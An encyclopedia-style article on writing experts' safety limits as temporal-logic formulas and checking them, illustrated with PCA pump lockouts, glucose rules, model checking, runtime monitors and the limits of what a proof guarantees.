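# Expert knowledge as hard limits in temporal-logic specifications of automated decision systems

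## What a temporal-logic boundary is

A temporal-logic boundary is a limit on how a system may behave over time, written as a formula that a computer can check. Such formulas suit machines and decision systems that take a series of actions, because the danger often lies in the order or spacing of those actions. In patient-controlled analgesia (PCA), for example, the patient presses a button and a bedside pump injects a small dose of an opioid, often morphine, into a vein. One dose is safe for most patients, but a patient may press again before the first dose has taken full effect, and several doses in quick succession can depress breathing and kill.

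The pump therefore has a lockout interval. UCSF's *Patient-Controlled Analgesia (PCA)*, a clinical guide, defines this as the period after a dose when the pump gives no more opioid, even if the patient presses the button. For an adult new to opioids, the guide lists 1 mg of morphine and a 10-minute lockout as common first settings. The Hospitalist's *Advantages of PCAs* gives a range of 5 to 15 minutes, based on how long an intravenous opioid takes to reach its peak effect. KSU SAnToS's *Open PCA Pump Requirements*, a public specification from a university research group, uses 6 minutes in its example. The example here uses a limit of 10 minutes.

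### From English to a formula

In English the rule is that after the pump starts a patient-requested dose, it must not start another for ten minutes. An engineer who wants a formula first picks atomic propositions, basic statements that are true or false in each state of the pump. One is enough here: *dose*, which is true in a state if a patient-requested dose starts in it. If each step of the model lasts one minute, the rule becomes

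G ( dose → ( X ¬dose ∧ XX ¬dose ∧ … ∧ X⁹ ¬dose ) )

G ("globally") means that the part in brackets must hold in every state of the run. The arrow means "if … then", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". X means "next", so X ¬dose means that no dose starts one step later, XX ¬dose means that none starts two steps later, and X⁹ is short for nine Xs in a row. A dose at minute 0 rules out doses at minutes 1 to 9, but another may start at minute 10. Because G applies the rule in every state, the count restarts with each dose.

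Two more operators complete the basic set. F ("finally") means *eventually*: F dose is true if a dose starts now or at any later step, however late. U means *until*: p U q is true if q becomes true at some step and p holds at every step before that. A weaker form, W, drops the demand that q ever becomes true, so p may simply hold for ever. With W and a second proposition, *expired*, which is true when the lockout timer has run out, the rule shrinks to

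G ( dose → X ( ¬dose W expired ) )

From the step after a dose, no new dose starts until the timer has run out. With U in place of W, the timer would also have to run out eventually, so a pump that a nurse switches off for good at minute 3 would break the rule. The short version has its own drawback, because the number ten is no longer in the formula but in whatever part of the model sets *expired*.

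### Four logics

Formulas with these operators belong to linear temporal logic (LTL), in which a formula is true or false of a single sequence of states. The pump satisfies a formula if every sequence it can produce does. Computation tree logic (CTL) treats the future as a branching tree and puts a quantifier in front of each temporal operator, either A for "on every branch" or E for "on some branch". CTL can therefore express possibility. For example, AG EF dose means that whatever has happened so far, the pump can still reach a state in which a dose starts, and no LTL formula can express that.

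Probabilistic CTL (PCTL) replaces A and E with bounds on probability. If the pump's clock can fail at random, an engineer might require P≤0.000001 [ F early ], which means the pump has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever starting a dose inside the lockout. Signal temporal logic (STL) describes quantities that vary continuously, such as flow rate or blood oxygen, and attaches time limits in real units to the operators. In STL the lockout is G ( dose → G₍₀,₁₀₎ ¬dose ), where the interval is in minutes and time doesn't have to be divided into steps.

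### Safety and liveness

The lockout rule is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. Any violation shows within finite time: once a second dose has started at minute 5, nothing the pump does later can mend it. A liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens, for example

G ( ( press ∧ expired ) → F dose )

Another requirement is that whenever the patient presses the button after the lockout is over, a dose eventually follows. No finite record can refute this, since the dose might still come later. Designers need both this kind of requirement and the kind that forbids doses during the lockout. A pump with a dead motor satisfies the lockout formula because it never gives a dose (logicians call this vacuous satisfaction), but it leaves the patient in pain.

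A deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "A dose follows within 30 seconds" is permanently violated once 30 seconds pass without a dose. This difference is easy to lose when a requirement is translated into logic, as *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software* (Kim, Ayoub and colleagues, 2011) shows. The paper comes from a joint project of the University of Pennsylvania and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One of the FDA's generic requirements for PCA pumps was that the pump issue an alert if someone pauses it for more than *t* minutes. The team wrote this as a "leads to" formula, which says that if the pump is paused and the clock has passed the limit, the alarm state eventually follows. That formula alone allows an alarm an hour late. The timing has to come from the model, where the team had added timeouts by hand.

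### Model checking

A model checker takes a model of the system (its states and the possible moves between them) and a formula. It either confirms that the formula holds for every behaviour of the model or returns a counterexample, a behaviour that breaks it. For LTL, the usual method is to build a second machine that accepts exactly the sequences that violate the formula, then search for a sequence that the model can also produce. If there is none, the formula holds. The main practical obstacle is size, because each added component multiplies the number of states.

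Suppose the pump is designed to clear its lockout timer whenever a nurse restarts it after a pause. A checker given this model and the first lockout formula could return the following trace.

| Minute | Event | Lockout timer (minutes left) | *dose* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Patient presses the button, dose starts | 10 | true |
| 1 | None | 9 | false |
| 2 | Nurse pauses the pump to change the vial | 8 | false |
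| 3 | Nurse restarts the pump, timer clears | 0 | false |
| 4 | Patient presses the button, dose starts | 10 | true |

The second dose comes four minutes after the first, so X⁴ ¬dose is false at minute 0 and the formula fails. The designer can replay the trace and find the fault at minute 3. A boundary that relies on the pump's own records can miss errors in them. If *expired* were the pump's own timer flag, the shorter formula would have missed this fault, because the flag turned true at minute 3 and ended the wait under that formula.

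Ordinary testing would expose this fault only if a tester happened to pause the pump between two presses. Vašíček, Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements with Event Calculus*, show that finding a fault can depend on such luck. They encoded the requirements of the open PCA pump, including the minimum time between doses, in event calculus, a logic of timed events related to temporal logic but distinct from it. They then ran fixed sequences of button presses, starting the pump at minute 60 and setting the maximum at two and a half patient doses in four hours. With presses at minutes 300, 340 and 380, the pump refused the third dose and the patient stayed under the maximum. With presses at minutes 100, 140 and 180, the total exceeded it. Early in the run, the four-hour window still included time before the pump had started, when no drug was flowing,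 so the pump seemed to have room for more doses. As the window moved forward, the steady background infusion replaced that drug-free time, and no requirement limited the background infusion. The people who wrote the specification confirmed that they had left the requirement out by accident.

The presses in both runs were 40 minutes apart, so the overdose would not have violated a ten-minute lockout. Vašíček and colleagues later let their tool vary the maximum dose and the length of the window, and it found an overdose even in an everyday sequence with a single press. After they repaired the requirements, the same search found no overdose. They do not call this a proof, since another sequence might still produce one. A model checker that finishes its search does give a proof, but only about the model and under its environment assumptions. In *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*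 (2023), for instance, a PCA pump provably gives no drug after a power failure as long as nobody unplugs it during treatment.

Kim and colleagues also used counterexamples to test a real pump. To bring the pump into a particular state, they asked the checker to prove that it could never get there. The counterexample was a list of inputs that led to the state. They formalised and verified 20 of the FDA's 97 requirements, and all 20 held. Another 23 could be written as formulas, but the model lacked the detail to check them. The other 54 could not be formalised, some because they were vague (flow interruptions "should be minimal") and some because they described features that a tester can only inspect on the finished pump.

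### Assertions and temporal formulas

A simpler device is the assertion, a condition that must be true whenever execution reaches a particular point in a program. For the lockout, a programmer could assert, just before the command that starts the motor, that the timer is at zero. An assertion checks one state at a time, so it cannot express "eventually", and it can take account of the past only through what is stored in variables. In the trace above, the assertion passes at minute 4 because the timer is at zero. If another part of the program can also start the motor, the assertion does not check those starts, whereas the temporal formula applies to the whole sequence of states, whichever part of the program started the pump.

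Assertions and temporal-logic boundaries overlap in one common case, when a condition on a single state must hold at every step. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015), for example, gives a contract for a PCA pump controller that requires the commanded flow rate to be zero whenever the controller is in either of its first two modes. Putting the operator G, which means "always", in front of this condition makes it a temporal formula.

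### Hard or soft, before or during use, stated or learned

A hard boundary is a rule that no permitted behaviour may break, whatever the benefit. The system may break a soft constraint, but incurs a penalty. The open pump specification sets both kinds of limit on the same quantity. If a prescription exceeds a drug's soft limit, the pump sounds a warning and asks the clinician to confirm; if it exceeds the hard limit, the pump rejects it. The lockout is hard for the patient, who cannot shorten it by pressing the button repeatedly. But in a separate requirement, KSU SAnToS also let a clinician order an extra dose of the same size, delivered more slowly over a period the clinician chooses. Even a hard boundary may cover only some actions, and the lockout formula does not cover this dose because *dose* stands for patient requests only.

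A hard boundary can be checked at design time or at runtime. At design time, a model checker checks a model of the system before the pump reaches a patient. At runtime, a separate component monitors the working system and intervenes. *Specification and Verification of Timing Properties in Interoperable Medical Systems* (2020) describes a monitoring application that reads the patient's blood oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide and commands the pump to stop if the readings suggest that breathing is failing. A shield, which replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one, also works at runtime. Runtime enforcement suits safety properties best, because a monitor has only a finite record, which can never establish that a promised dose will not come. Design-time and runtime checking work well together. *Distributed Real-Time Emulation of Formally-Defined Patterns for Safe Medical Device Control*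 (2010) describes a software wrapper that sits between a syringe pump and its commands to prevent doses from coming too often. The wrapper is an instance of a design that its developers could verify beforehand.

The number in a limit can come from an expert or from an algorithm. A physician prescribes the lockout, so it is an expert's limit, even where data prompted the choice. The University of Minnesota Medical Center made ten minutes its standard after a review of its records for the first half of 2004 found severe respiratory depression in 8% of PCA patients, according to *Implementation of standard order sets for patient-controlled analgesia*. *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) belongs to a line of work in which the engineer fixes the shape of a formula, leaves a number such as the ten blank, and has software find values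 for it from the system's behaviour. A number found this way describes how the system behaves, but whether patients are safe at that number is a medical question. A limit's origin does not determine whether it is hard, since a designer can enforce a learned limit without exception or treat an expert's limit as a penalty.

### History

The philosopher Arthur Prior developed logics of tense in the 1950s and saw early on that they might apply to computing, but computer scientists didn't adopt them until the 1970s. Pnueli (1977) proposed temporal logic for reasoning about programs, especially concurrent ones, which run several parts at once and have no single final result to inspect. He reduced the existing notions of correctness to two, invariance (a property holds throughout the execution) and eventuality, which correspond roughly to safety and liveness.

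Soon afterwards Leslie Lamport examined the logical foundations of the proposal in *"Sometime" Is Sometimes "Not Never"*, whose title refers to the difference between linear and branching time. On a single sequence, "a dose comes sometime" and "it is not the case that a dose never comes" mean the same thing. On a tree of possible futures, the first can mean a dose on every branch and the second a dose on at least one. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced CTL for branching time in 1981. Around the same time, they developed the first model checkers, as did Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis independently. Hardware designers became the heaviest users of model checking. From the 2000s researchers also applied it to clinical guidelines, the published recommendations on how to treat a condition. They translated the text into a model and checked it against formulas about the order and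 timing of treatment.

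## How an expert's limit becomes a formula

Experts rarely state a limit in a form a checker can use. A doctor might tell a patient with diabetes to "avoid low glucose", or call a lung cancer "operable". Turning such a phrase into a formula takes several decisions, and each can change which behaviours the limit forbids. The engineer asks the expert for the limit and the reason behind it. Together they choose what to measure, define the vague words, set thresholds and time windows, and list the exceptions. The engineer then picks a logic, writes the formula and tries it on example traces with the expert, who can judge a trace without reading logic.

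### The limit and its reason

Turning an expert's limit into a formula starts with the reason for the limit, because later choices depend on it. For example, low blood glucose harms people with diabetes in at least two ways. A deep low deprives the brain of glucose and can quickly cause confusion, seizures or coma. Repeated mild lows dull the warning symptoms, so the person may not notice the next one. "Avoid low glucose" could refer to either harm, but a limit against deep lows has to depend on how far glucose falls, while a limit against repeated mild lows has to depend on total time spent low.

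Asking experts can also bring out requirements that the original text omitted. In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) describe work with Collins Aerospace on the software controller of an aircraft engine. The company defined 14 requirements in English, with 20 test cases. After talking to its experts and going through the test cases, the researchers had 42 formal requirements, 28 of them added to spell out the original 14. Test cases help because they record behaviour that experts have already judged right or wrong.

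### Measurements and vague words

An atomic proposition must refer to something measurable. Many people with type 1 diabetes wear a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor under the skin that gives a reading every five minutes. If *g* is the latest reading in mg/dL, then g < 70 is a usable proposition. A formula built on *g* constrains the readings, so it misses a low that falls between two readings and is affected by any sensor error.

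Other terms don't correspond to a single measurement. Sesen, Peake and colleagues (2014), in *Lung Cancer Assistant*, built a prototype to support decisions at the weekly meetings where hospital teams choose treatments. They extracted 84 treatment rules from four British, European and American guidelines and found the wording generally open to interpretation, with terms such as "operable" and "suitable for concurrent radiotherapy". The clinicians on the project had to decide what these terms meant.

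Under the guidelines, fitness for surgery depends on factors such as the risk of death around the operation, heart capacity, lung function and quality of life afterwards. The national audit database behind the prototype did not cover all of these, so the team instead used performance status (a score from 0 to 4 for how well a patient manages daily life) and whether the patient also had cardiovascular disease. A patient with a good score and no cardiovascular disease could therefore count as operable despite badly damaged lungs.

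The rules' recommendations matched the recorded treatment exactly in 57% of cases and at least partly in 79%, and they favoured surgery more often than the clinicians had. The stand-ins may explain some of the mismatch, but so may the guidelines themselves or the clinicians' reasons for departing from them. The match rate doesn't show how much each contributed.

The Lung Cancer Assistant has no temporal operators, partly because the database does not record a patient's treatment as a sequence and partly because the tool is used for a single meeting. Each rule is a condition on one state. A temporal formula also needs its conditions defined, since G ( operable → … ) is no more precise than the definition of *operable*.

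### Thresholds, time windows and exceptions

A common rule in diabetes care is that glucose should always stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Lamp, Silvetti and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Based Learning Approach to Explore Diabetes Patient Behaviors*, write it as G ( g ≥ 70 ∧ g ≤ 180 ), where G means "always". They then divided 21 patients into groups by the percentage of time each spent in that range, and the best-controlled group began at 79%. Read literally, the formula is false for a patient who is in range 80% of the time and also for one who is in range 20% of the time. Clinicians commonly use the percentage instead.

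The threshold may also vary between patients. Lamp and colleagues used software to fit a lower and an upper bound to each patient's hourly data, and the bounds differed from person to person. A clinician still has to judge whether the bounds are safe, as with any number learned from data.

Even with the threshold fixed at 70, "avoid low glucose" has at least three readings:

- **Floor rule:** glucose is never below 70.
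- **15-minute rule:** glucose is never below 70 for more than 15 minutes at a stretch.
- **4% rule:** glucose is below 70 for less than 4% of the day. Since 4% of 288 readings is 11.52, this allows at most 11 low readings, or 55 minutes.

An expert might want an exception for readings from a newly fitted sensor, which can be unreliable. If the proposition *valid* is true when a reading is trustworthy, the floor rule becomes G ( valid → g ≥ 70 ). If the sensor never produces a valid reading, this formula holds vacuously, however low the patient's glucose goes. The engineer can rule this out by adding a second formula that limits how long *valid* may stay false.

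Some exceptions cancel a duty that has already begun. For instance, a pump should give a dose after a valid press unless a nurse pauses it first. *Developing controlled natural language for formal specification patterns using AI assistants* (2025) presents a six-field form for requirements, in which the "release" field holds the event that ends the duty early. Having a separate field reminds whoever fills in the form to ask the expert about such events.

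### Choosing the logic

The glucose rules contain measured values and minutes, so STL suits them. The floor rule is G ( g ≥ 70 ). The 15-minute rule is

G F[0,15] ( g ≥ 70 )

where the brackets give the time window in minutes, with both ends included. At every moment, there must be a reading of at least 70 either now or within the next 15 minutes. With a reading every five minutes the window covers four readings, so the formula fails when four in a row are low.

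A good way to choose a logic is to try the expert's hardest sentence in the simplest candidate. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Ensemble Logic for Integrative Representation of the Entirety of Clinical Trials*, propose a new logic partly because, they argue, metric temporal logic (LTL with time limits) cannot express a schedule in which the second dose comes exactly 14 days after the first and a visit takes place a week after that. In fact nesting two operators is enough, with the windows here in days:

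G ( dose1 → F[14,14] ( dose2 ∧ F[7,7] visit ) )

The 4% rule is harder, because STL has no operator that adds up separate spells. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, added one and called the result CT-STL. Their operator C comes with a threshold τ, and C≥τ[a,b] φ means that φ is true for a total of at least τ time steps in the window. If *day* stands for the window of 288 readings, the 4% rule is

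¬ C≥11.52 day ( g < 70 )

They wrote two companion limits in the same way. Glucose may be above 180 for less than 25% of the day, and must be between 70 and 180 for at least 70% of it. The 70% limit is redundant, because a day that meets the limits on low and high glucose has at most 11 low readings and 71 high ones, which leaves at least 206 in range, and only 202 are needed. Chen and colleagues encode a cumulative limit from engineering, an electrical standard under which the voltage from a small generator may exceed 1.7 times its nominal peak for no more than 1.6 milliseconds in total in any minute.

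STL can express cumulative time when readings come at fixed steps, which is the setting of Chen and colleagues' own logic, though they say STL cannot express it at all. An engineer could write the 4% rule in STL by listing every possible set of twelve readings in the day and requiring at least one reading in each set to be 70 or more. This is impractical because there are more than 10²⁰ such sets. The new operator keeps the formula short enough to read. An earlier alternative, Signal Convolution Logic, can also express totals, but its users must choose a weighting function and it has no "until".

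### Robustness values

STL can grade a trace as well as pass or fail it. The robustness value is a number that is positive when the trace satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. The value for a whole formula comes from the values of its parts:

| Formula | True at time t if | Robustness value at t |
|---|---|---|
| g ≥ c | the reading at t is at least c | g(t) − c |
| ¬φ | φ is false at t | the value of φ with its sign reversed |
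| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ are both true at t | the smaller of the two values |
| G[a,b] φ | φ is true at every time from t+a to t+b | the smallest value of φ in that window |
| F[a,b] φ | φ is true at some time from t+a to t+b | the largest value of φ in that window |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | ψ is true at some time t′ in the window, and φ is true from t until just before t′ | for each t′, the smaller of ψ's value at t′ and φ's lowest value before t′; then the largest of these |
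| C≥τ[a,b] φ | φ is true for at least τ steps in the window | the τ-th largest value of φ in the window, with τ rounded up |

The verdict stays the same as long as every value that the formula compares with a threshold changes by less than the absolute value of the robustness. A robustness of zero does not determine the verdict. For example, a reading of 70 satisfies g ≥ 70 but violates g > 70, and both have robustness 0.

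The rule for C is easy to get wrong by hand. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a formula requires at least four of seven readings to exceed a threshold, and the readings differ from the threshold by 1, 2, 3, 6, 9, −1 and 4. The robustness should be the fourth largest difference, which is 3, but the paper gives it as 4.

### Trying the glucose rules on two traces

The last step is to show the expert some traces and compare the expert's verdict on each with the result of evaluating the formula. Suppose the two dips below come from different days, and the twelve readings shown are the lowest of each day.

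| Minute | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow dip | 88 | 77 | 69 | 67 | 66 | 66 | 67 | 69 | 74 | 80 | 86 | 91 |
| Deep dip | 71 | 64 | 56 | 49 | 43 | 40 | 41 | 46 | 53 | 61 | 68 | 75 |

If each reading represents five minutes, glucose is below 70 for 30 minutes in the shallow dip and 50 minutes in the deep one.

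| Rule | Shallow dip, lowest 66 | Deep dip, lowest 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Floor rule | fails, −4 | fails, −30 |
| 15-minute rule | fails, −3 | fails, −24 |
| 4% rule | passes, +21 | passes, +5 |

For the floor rule, the robustness value is the lowest reading minus 70, which gives 66 − 70 = −4 and 40 − 70 = −30. A sensor that reads 5 mg/dL too low could by itself cause the first failure but not the second. For the 15-minute rule, the robustness value is the highest reading in each run of four, minus 70, taken for the run where this is lowest. In the shallow dip, that run is 67, 66, 66, 67, which gives 67 − 70 = −3.

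The deep dip could leave a person unconscious, but it passes the 4% rule because it has only ten low readings, and breaking the rule takes twelve. The robustness value does not reflect the danger either. It is +5 because it depends on the twelfth-lowest reading of the day, which is 75. It would still be +5 if the eleven lowest readings were all 20.

None of the three rules matches the judgment of an expert who tolerates the shallow dip and rejects the deep one. One repair is to keep the 4% rule for total time and add a lower floor for depth, for instance G ( g ≥ 54 ). The combined formula passes the shallow dip with a value of +12 and fails the deep one with −14. To find the problem, the expert and the engineer needed only two traces that the expert would judge differently, not a model of the patient or the device.

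Chen and colleagues tested their limits on 100 simulated days of glucose readings, with varying meals and insulin. A monitor read each trace as it arrived and tracked the lowest and highest robustness values still possible, so it could stop once the verdict was certain. In one simulated day, glucose was above 180 for three periods of 170, 130 and 80 minutes. The limit was 25% of the day, or 360 minutes, and the monitor reported the violation at about 20:55, during the third period. On average, stopping early saved 17.5% of the simulation time. For the three limits combined, simulation time fell from 11.62 to 10.14 seconds, but the monitor's calculations took 92 seconds. That extra time would hardly matter on a device that receives one reading every five minutes. The experiment measured the monitor's speed. Testing whether an insulin controller keeps patients within the limits would require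 a different kind of study.

### Specification patterns

Most limits resemble limits that someone has written before. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, proposed a catalogue of recurring forms, each with a ready-made formula, so that engineers would not have to start from nothing. When the three later examined more than 600 specifications written by researchers and users of checking tools, over 94% fitted one of the patterns. Three of the patterns cover many expert limits:

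| Pattern | Meaning | LTL formula | Example for a PCA pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | P never happens | G ¬P | The pump never runs with the door open |
| Response | whenever P happens, S eventually follows | G ( P → F S ) | An empty vial leads to an alarm |
| Precedence | P does not happen before S has happened | ¬P W S | No dose starts before a nurse confirms the prescription |

Each pattern also has a scope, the part of the run in which it applies. The scope can be the whole run, the time before or after some event, or the time between two events. The pump's lockout, G ( dose → X ( ¬dose W expired ) ), is the absence pattern with a scope that runs from one dose until the timer expires. Later templates keep this layout. *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (2026), a review of restricted forms of English for writing requirements, describes one set for embedded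 systems in which the writer picks a scope and then a property with or without time limits. Other patterns cover probabilities and robots, and *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (2025) looks for new ones in space missions.

Even the right pattern can have several meanings. Aiba, Waga and colleagues (2025), in *A Variety of Request-Response Specifications*, distinguish six versions of the response pattern and choose between them with up to three yes-or-no questions. They ask whether several requests may be waiting at once, if so whether one response settles them all, and whether a response may come without a request. An expert can answer these questions. On a PCA pump, a patient may press several times before the motor starts, one dose should settle all those presses, and no patient-requested dose should start without a press. The standard formula G (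 press → F dose ) omits the last condition, so a pump that also gives doses nobody asked for would satisfy it. LTL would not be enough if every request needed its own response, as when each coin in a vending machine must buy something, because it cannot count an unlimited number of waiting requests.

### Forms and menus

Several tools turn patterns into forms, so the expert or engineer never types a formula. In NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), the user writes a sentence with fields for scope, condition, component, timing and response, such as "Rover shall always satisfy battery > 0". FRET then produces the formula and a diagram of its meaning. Farrell and colleagues had the impression that their industrial partners found the diagrams useful for thinking about their own systems. Only experiments on people can show whether such forms reduce errors.

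The sentences look like English but have fixed meanings, which can differ from what a reader expects. If the user leaves the timing field empty, FRET assumes "eventually". Without "always", the rover's requirement would hold as long as the battery was charged at some moment, which would turn a safety property into a liveness property. Farrell and colleagues give a lung-ventilator requirement that reads "when off System shall after 15 minutes satisfy !resumeVentilation", where the exclamation mark means "not". *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025), which lists FRET's timing options, defines "after" so that the response must also be false until then. The sentence therefore also requires *resumeVentilation* to be true for the first 15 minutes, though an English reader might take it only as a ban that begins after 15 minutes.

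Some requirements do not fit the form. Farrell and colleagues could write 121 of 142 ventilator requirements in FRET. They had no direct way to write "for every sensor" in the aircraft engine requirements, so they relied on a naming convention.

A form can also show traces while the user fills it in. In *Specification and Runtime Verification of Temporal Assessments in Simulink*, Rajhans, Mavrommati and colleagues (2021) describe such a feature in a product of their employer, MathWorks. The user chooses a template, such as a bounds check or a trigger and response, and the tool draws made-up signals that would pass or fail. The menus separate "whenever the condition is true" from "the condition becomes true", a difference that is easy to miss in English. When the tool later checks a simulation, it marks the moments when the trigger is absent as "untested" instead of "pass". This label makes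 vacuous satisfaction visible, and the developers chose it because engineers found it confusing to see a pass for a rule that had not been triggered.

Li and colleagues used their Temporal Ensemble Logic to build a prototype for clinical trials. In this logic, □ₜ φ means that φ holds on each of the next *t* days, counting today, and ◇ₜ φ means that it holds on at least one of them. A researcher picks events, eligibility criteria and time limits from drop-down lists. The system then uses templates to turn these choices into a formula, which it checks against patients' records. One of their examples is an Alzheimer's trial with a baseline visit within 4 weeks, 24 weeks of treatment, follow-up within the next 10 weeks and an outcome assessment at week 38.

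Li and colleagues call the system an early-stage prototype. They use only a restricted part of the logic, because no algorithm can decide every question about formulas in the full logic. The menus' vocabulary is also limited, covering only 63% of the eligibility terms the team extracted from Alzheimer's trials.

The user still has to supply the time limits. The paper's general formula for exclusion criteria has two windows, one beginning at the start event and the other at the later event that anchors the trial. The length of each window is a variable, and the formula holds if some pair of lengths satisfies it. Both lengths can be one day, so a patient would pass if they lacked the excluding condition on just those two days. The formula excludes the intended patients only after someone who knows the disease replaces the variables with numbers.

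## What a proved boundary does and does not guarantee

When a model checker confirms a boundary, it proves that every behaviour of the model satisfies the formula, provided the environment assumptions hold. For the lockout on a PCA pump, the model is an engineer's description of the pump, and the formula requires at least ten minutes between doses. The assumptions describe what the engineer didn't design, such as the patient, the nurses and the power supply. A patient can still receive two doses four minutes apart if the pump on the ward differs from the model, if an assumption fails, or if the formula doesn't capture what the physician meant.

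### The model

Suppose the model contains one pump and one patient, and verification shows that the lockout holds. Four minutes after a dose, a nurse finds the patient still in pain and injects more morphine by hand. A second pump, left running after surgery, could also give the patient more morphine. The proof remains correct in both cases because *dose* refers only to doses that the modeled pump starts at the patient's request.

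To cover these cases, the engineer could define a wider proposition, *opioid*, which is true whenever a dose from any source starts, and add to the model a nurse who may inject at any time. The checker would then return a counterexample, because the pump cannot prevent an injection by hand. If the pump were connected to the ward's medication records, it could hold back its own dose after an injection, but a nurse could still inject after a pump dose. To rule out the remaining cases, the engineer has to assume that nurses give no opioid by hand during a lockout, and the hospital has to ensure that they don't.

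A proof also covers only the settings in the model. *TLA+-Bench* (2026) notes that a verdict from TLC, the model checker for the specification language TLA+, is exact for the configuration the user supplied but does not establish correctness in general. A pump that passes with a ten-minute lockout needs another check if a physician prescribes a six-minute one.

In *TEMPORA* (2025), a paper on checking timed systems, "every behaviour" means every behaviour that continues forever and in which time keeps advancing. If a modelling mistake freezes the pump right after its first dose, such a check excludes every run that contains a dose, and the lockout passes on the remaining runs. Engineers therefore check separately that the model can always take another step.

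### Environment assumptions

Assumptions enter the proof as the first half of an implication. Dinh and Holvoet, in *A framework for verifying autonomous robotic agents against environment assumptions*, verified the decision software of a drone that inspects electricity pylons. They asked the checker to prove

assumptions → property

The team treated the sensors, and the algorithms that interpret sensor data, as part of the environment. The proof covered the software that sorts measurements into categories such as "battery low" and the policy that picks the next action. Some of the assumptions came from the team's knowledge of drones and others from counterexamples. When a checker returns a run that breaks the property, the engineer has to decide whether that run could really happen, a judgment the checker can't test. If the run is impossible, the engineer adds an assumption that excludes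 it.

A requirement to act usually needs more assumptions than a requirement to refrain. To prove that the drone eventually visits every inspection point, Dinh and Holvoet had to assume that someone configures and starts the mission, that the operator never aborts it, and that after some point nothing blocks the drone. Likewise, the pump satisfies the lockout even without power, but it gives a dose on request only if it has power, drug in the vial and a clear line into the vein.

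Aniculăesei (2024), in *Engineering of Safety in Automated Safety-Critical Systems*, addresses hazards that arise when every component works as designed but an assumption no longer holds. The remedy is to write down each assumption at design time and build a runtime monitor for it, separate from the monitor for the safety rule. Separate monitors help because a run can break an assumption and still satisfy the rule. On a PCA pump, for example, an assumption monitor could alert staff to an opioid injection recorded during treatment, even if the doses happened to be ten minutes apart. The proof would no longer apply to that patient, and the next injection might come sooner.

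### Measurement margins

If a glucose sensor can be wrong by up to 10 mg/dL in either direction, a proof of G(*g* ≥ 70), where *g* is the reading, guarantees only that the true value is at least 60 whenever the sensor takes a reading. To guarantee 70, the engineer has to prove G(*g* ≥ 80).

Delay matters less for this rule, because each true value turns up in a later reading that the proof also covers. It matters more when a rule ties an action to the current reading. Take the rule that an insulin pump gives insulin only while the latest reading is at least 70:

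G ( insulin → g ≥ 70 )

The sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, which lags behind glucose in the blood. Suppose the lag is 10 minutes, a new reading arrives every 5 minutes, and blood glucose falls by at most 2 mg/dL per minute.

| Source of error | Reduction | Lowest true value at which the pump may give insulin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
| Sensor error of up to 10 | 10 | 60 |
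| Lag of 10 minutes | 20 | 40 |
| Up to 5 minutes since the last reading | 10 | 30 |

The true value is at least c − e − r·d, where *c* is the limit on the reading, *e* the largest sensor error, *r* the fastest rate of fall and *d* the age of the information. A pump that provably obeys the rule could therefore give insulin to a person whose true glucose is 30, which is low enough to cause a seizure. Raising the limit from 70 to 110 would guarantee a true glucose of at least 70, but the pump would then withhold insulin from people who are steady at 100. The worst cases rarely coincide, but an absolute proof has to allow for the possibility. The values of *e*, *r* and *d* are also environment assumptions, and a loose sensor can produce errors larger than *e*.

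The same applies to distances. *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) gives requirements for a car that parks itself. One requires the object detector to report every real pedestrian within a certain range at almost the correct position. Others keep the planned path, say, 1 metre from obstacles and the car within 0.2 metres of that path. If the detector can misplace an obstacle by 0.3 metres, the guaranteed distance from the real obstacle is only 0.5 metres. This guarantee also assumes that the detector misses no obstacles, which engineers can test on images but cannot prove from the planning software.

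Sometimes no sensor measures the quantity in the formula. Bensalem and colleagues also give rules for a machine that infuses an anaesthetic. The machine should inject more if the drug concentration at the site of action is too low for the required level of sedation, and nothing if the concentration is too high. A mathematical model of the patient predicts this concentration from the doses given. A proof about the concentration therefore applies only to the predicted value, which can be wrong for a patient who clears the drug unusually slowly.

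### The formula

Safety properties only forbid certain behavior, so a system that does nothing, like the pump with the dead motor, satisfies most of them. The lockout therefore also needs a rule requiring the pump to respond to a valid press, preferably within a deadline. Bensalem and colleagues restrict their language to safety properties, arguing that a fixed deadline can often replace "eventually".

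The formula can also differ from the sentence it came from. One of Bensalem and colleagues' examples says in English that if a car is not stopped, it has not identified a stop sign in the last 0.3 seconds. Their formula instead forbids a car from going more than 0.3 seconds without stopping after it identifies a sign. A car still moving 0.1 seconds after it identifies a sign breaks the English sentence but satisfies the formula. The formula is more sensible because no car can stop instantly, but a proof of it would not establish the English sentence that a safety manager reads.

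### Vacuous satisfaction

Suppose an engineer forgets to connect the button in the model. *Press* is then never true, and the rule that a dose follows a valid press, G ( ( press ∧ expired ) → F dose ), holds vacuously. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe vacuity detection as a search for properties that still hold after someone makes them stricter. For the pump, the tool replaces "F dose" with "false", which gives

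G ¬ ( press ∧ expired )

If this stricter formula also passes, "F dose" made no difference to the result. A more direct method is to check whether the trigger can occur at all. The tool described in *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) does this whenever a rule of the form "if α, then …" passes. It uses a model checker to test the CTL formula EF α, which is true if some run reaches a state where α is true. If the formula is false, the tool reports that the rule passed vacuously.

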